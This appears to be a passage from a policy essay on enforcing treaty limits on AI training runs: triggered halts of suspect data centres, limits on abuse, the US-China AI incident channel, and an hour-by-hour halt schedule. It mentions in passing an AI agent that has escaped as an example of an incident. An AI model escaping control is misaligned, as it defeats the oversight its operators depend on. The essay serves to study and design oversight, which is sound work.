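An automatic trigger reduces the first fear, because if a traffic reading starts the halt, the rival doesn't choose the moment. But an alarm could go off during a crisis. Each country could therefore name a few military clusters in advance, with a limit on their size, where an alarm leads only to sealed storage and slower connections between chips. A violator would want to hide its run in one of these clusters, so the limit would have to be low, perhaps 1,000 chips.

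Trade measures offer some evidence of how states react to steps that are easy to undo. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The previous year's dispute over the Entity List went further and ended with both governments suspending some restrictions. China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later in November 2026.

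So a reversible step can start a chain of retaliation. Reversibility seems to have helped afterwards, because each government could withdraw its measures without having destroyed anything. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new chip limits will test the truce again. These were open-ended commercial restrictions with no check attached, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a ten-day halt it had agreed to in a treaty.

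### Abuse and halts that outlast the suspicion

An accuser deciding for itself won't give full weight to the innocent party's loss, and may even welcome it. If it counts a rival's loss of 2 as a gain, its threshold for ordering a halt falls from 11 per cent to about 5. Because a halt does little damage, a government might order one for the commercial benefit or to see how the other side reacts.

If each country could order only a limited number of halts, say five a year, it would have to save them for its strongest suspicions, and a bluff would use one up. If halts were mutual, the accuser would also have to idle its own chips each time.

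Agreeing on the number may be difficult. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and they could not settle how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments about computing limits, with opponents presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. If 85 per cent of halts hit innocent sites, opponents could cite that record too, so the parties should publish the expected rate of false alarms before the first one happens.

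A halt can also last longer than the suspicion behind it. An official who lifts one before the suspicion is resolved risks blame if the suspected run turns out to have been real, but is unlikely to be blamed much for waiting another week. An expiry date addresses this. An American judge who issues an emergency order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for only 14 days, with one extension of the same length. After that, the court needs a hearing to continue it.

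Finke considers having whole agreements expire on a set date, with a vote on renewal at the end. The date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to speed up, and lobbyists know exactly when to press for an end. In a ten-day halt the preparation hardly matters, but the lobbying does, because a firm losing millions a week will press its government to keep inspectors out until the halt expires, unless time spent waiting for access doesn't count toward the ten days.

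### Whether the US-China channel could carry a halt notice

The accuser has to reach someone with authority in the other capital within an hour or two. The only channel between the United States and China that might allow this is the one for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026.

It grew out of trade talks. Fudan University noted in May, citing Reuters, that the two trade negotiating teams now did most of the AI coordination. The teams discussed AI again in consultations just before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls those exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

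The U.S. and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

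Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but by mid-November public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the work on the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

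The channel could probably transmit a halt notice, but there are three problems. First, there is no agreement to enforce, so Beijing would have no duty to respond to a complaint about a training run. Second, Bessent described a country warning the other about its own models, for instance that an agent has escaped. A halt notice is an accusation against the recipient, which a government may refer to its lawyers rather than answer at once. Third, if trade officials run the line, they may well treat a halt as something to exchange for tariff concessions, much as Washington released the H20 for a share of the revenue.

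Older channels have handled accusations and inspections better. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes as a frequent model for the AI channel. The centres operate around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, and under New START these included notices of inspections. Much of their value came from routine, because officers who handle messages every day will not mistake an inspection notice for an ultimatum. A US-China channel could build the same habit by carrying declarations of approved training runs, so that officers would receive a halt notice as one of many standard forms.

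Military contacts between the United States and China have grown, but slowly. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. The memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

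A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is another reason to count four hours of silence as consent.

### A suspect site of 10,000 chips, hour by hour

The schedule below applies these safeguards to the hypothetical data centre, which now has resident inspectors and an automatic alarm that is assumed to sound as soon as traffic triples. The last column shows how much computation a forbidden run would have done by each point in the schedule. The draft agreement's limits are 10²³ FLOP for changes to an existing model and 10²⁴ for a new one.

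| Hour | What happens | FLOP done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm alerts the operator, the resident inspectors and duty officers in both governments | 0 |
| 1 | The inspectors have sealed the storage and put the site's outside connections through their own device | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 2 | The operator's explanation is due. The head of the inspectorate finds it inadequate, orders a halt and sends the host government written grounds | 7.2 × 10²² |
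| 2.5 | The operator has copied the memory of 30 servers that the inspectors picked, stopped the job and cut the power. The inspectors seal the switches | 9 × 10²² |
| 6 | The host government has replied, or its silence counts as consent | No change |
| 24 | The other government has requested a full inspection, handed over its evidence and idled 10,000 of its own chips. Otherwise the halt ends | No change |
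| 48 | The full team is inside at the latest | No change |
| 50 | If the host contested the order at once, the three judges have ruled | No change |
| 96–144 | The inspectors report | No change |

The power goes off about 17 minutes before the run would reach the lower limit. If the alarm came half an hour late, the run would pass that limit but not the higher one, which it would reach at about hour 28. The other government has until hour 24 to decide whether to support the alarm, so it can ask for more evidence, talk to the operator's government or drop the matter. If it supports the alarm, its own chips stay off for as many hours as the suspect's.

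Suppose the inspectors clear the operator at hour 144, reporting that the traffic came from a network test. They remove the seals, the operator restarts from its last checkpoint, and the other government switches its own chips back on once they have been off for the same number of hours. After a day of testing, the operator has lost about $3.3 million to $5 million at 2025 rental prices, which the common fund covers. Both governments receive the same short report, which records the cause of the alarm so that the inspectorate can adjust the trigger. The halt counts as one of the five the accuser is allowed that year.

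Suppose the inspectors confirm the violation by finding a checkpoint from an undeclared run. This could happen within a day of the halt, because examining stored files takes only hours. The model is at most a tenth finished. The site stays off until the inspectors have traced every copy of the checkpoint, starting with the network records for the first hour, before the outside connections were under control. They also look for similar traffic at the operator's other sites. The accuser restarts its own chips at once, and the host compensates it for its loss. The case then goes to the Executive Council, where the host may hold a veto over any penalty, but the host can't finish the run while the Council debates.

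If the host refuses to let the full team in, it has broken the agreement by hour 48, whether or not it trained anything. If the chips are off, the accuser can wait, because the power company's meter and infrared satellite images would show a restart. The ten-day clock pauses, and suppliers stop new chip deliveries to the host until inspectors get in. Daley suggests escalating consequences of this kind, starting with closer inspection or a suspension of market access.

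The host may instead order the resident inspectors out at hour 2 and keep the chips running. The run then crosses the higher limit at hour 28, and no hold on shipments or cloud accounts will stop it in time. The refusal is also evidence of a violation. If 80 per cent of violators would refuse but only 5 per cent of innocent hosts would, the probability of a violation rises from 15 to about 74 per cent, above the 53 per cent threshold for an air strike.

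That result depends on setting the harm from escalation at 20, which looks far too low for a strike on a country with nuclear weapons. At 90 or more, a strike isn't worthwhile even if the accuser is certain of a violation, and the accuser has no good option left. For a cluster of this size, the parties can avoid this only if they install a lock before the first alarm that the operator can't open alone.
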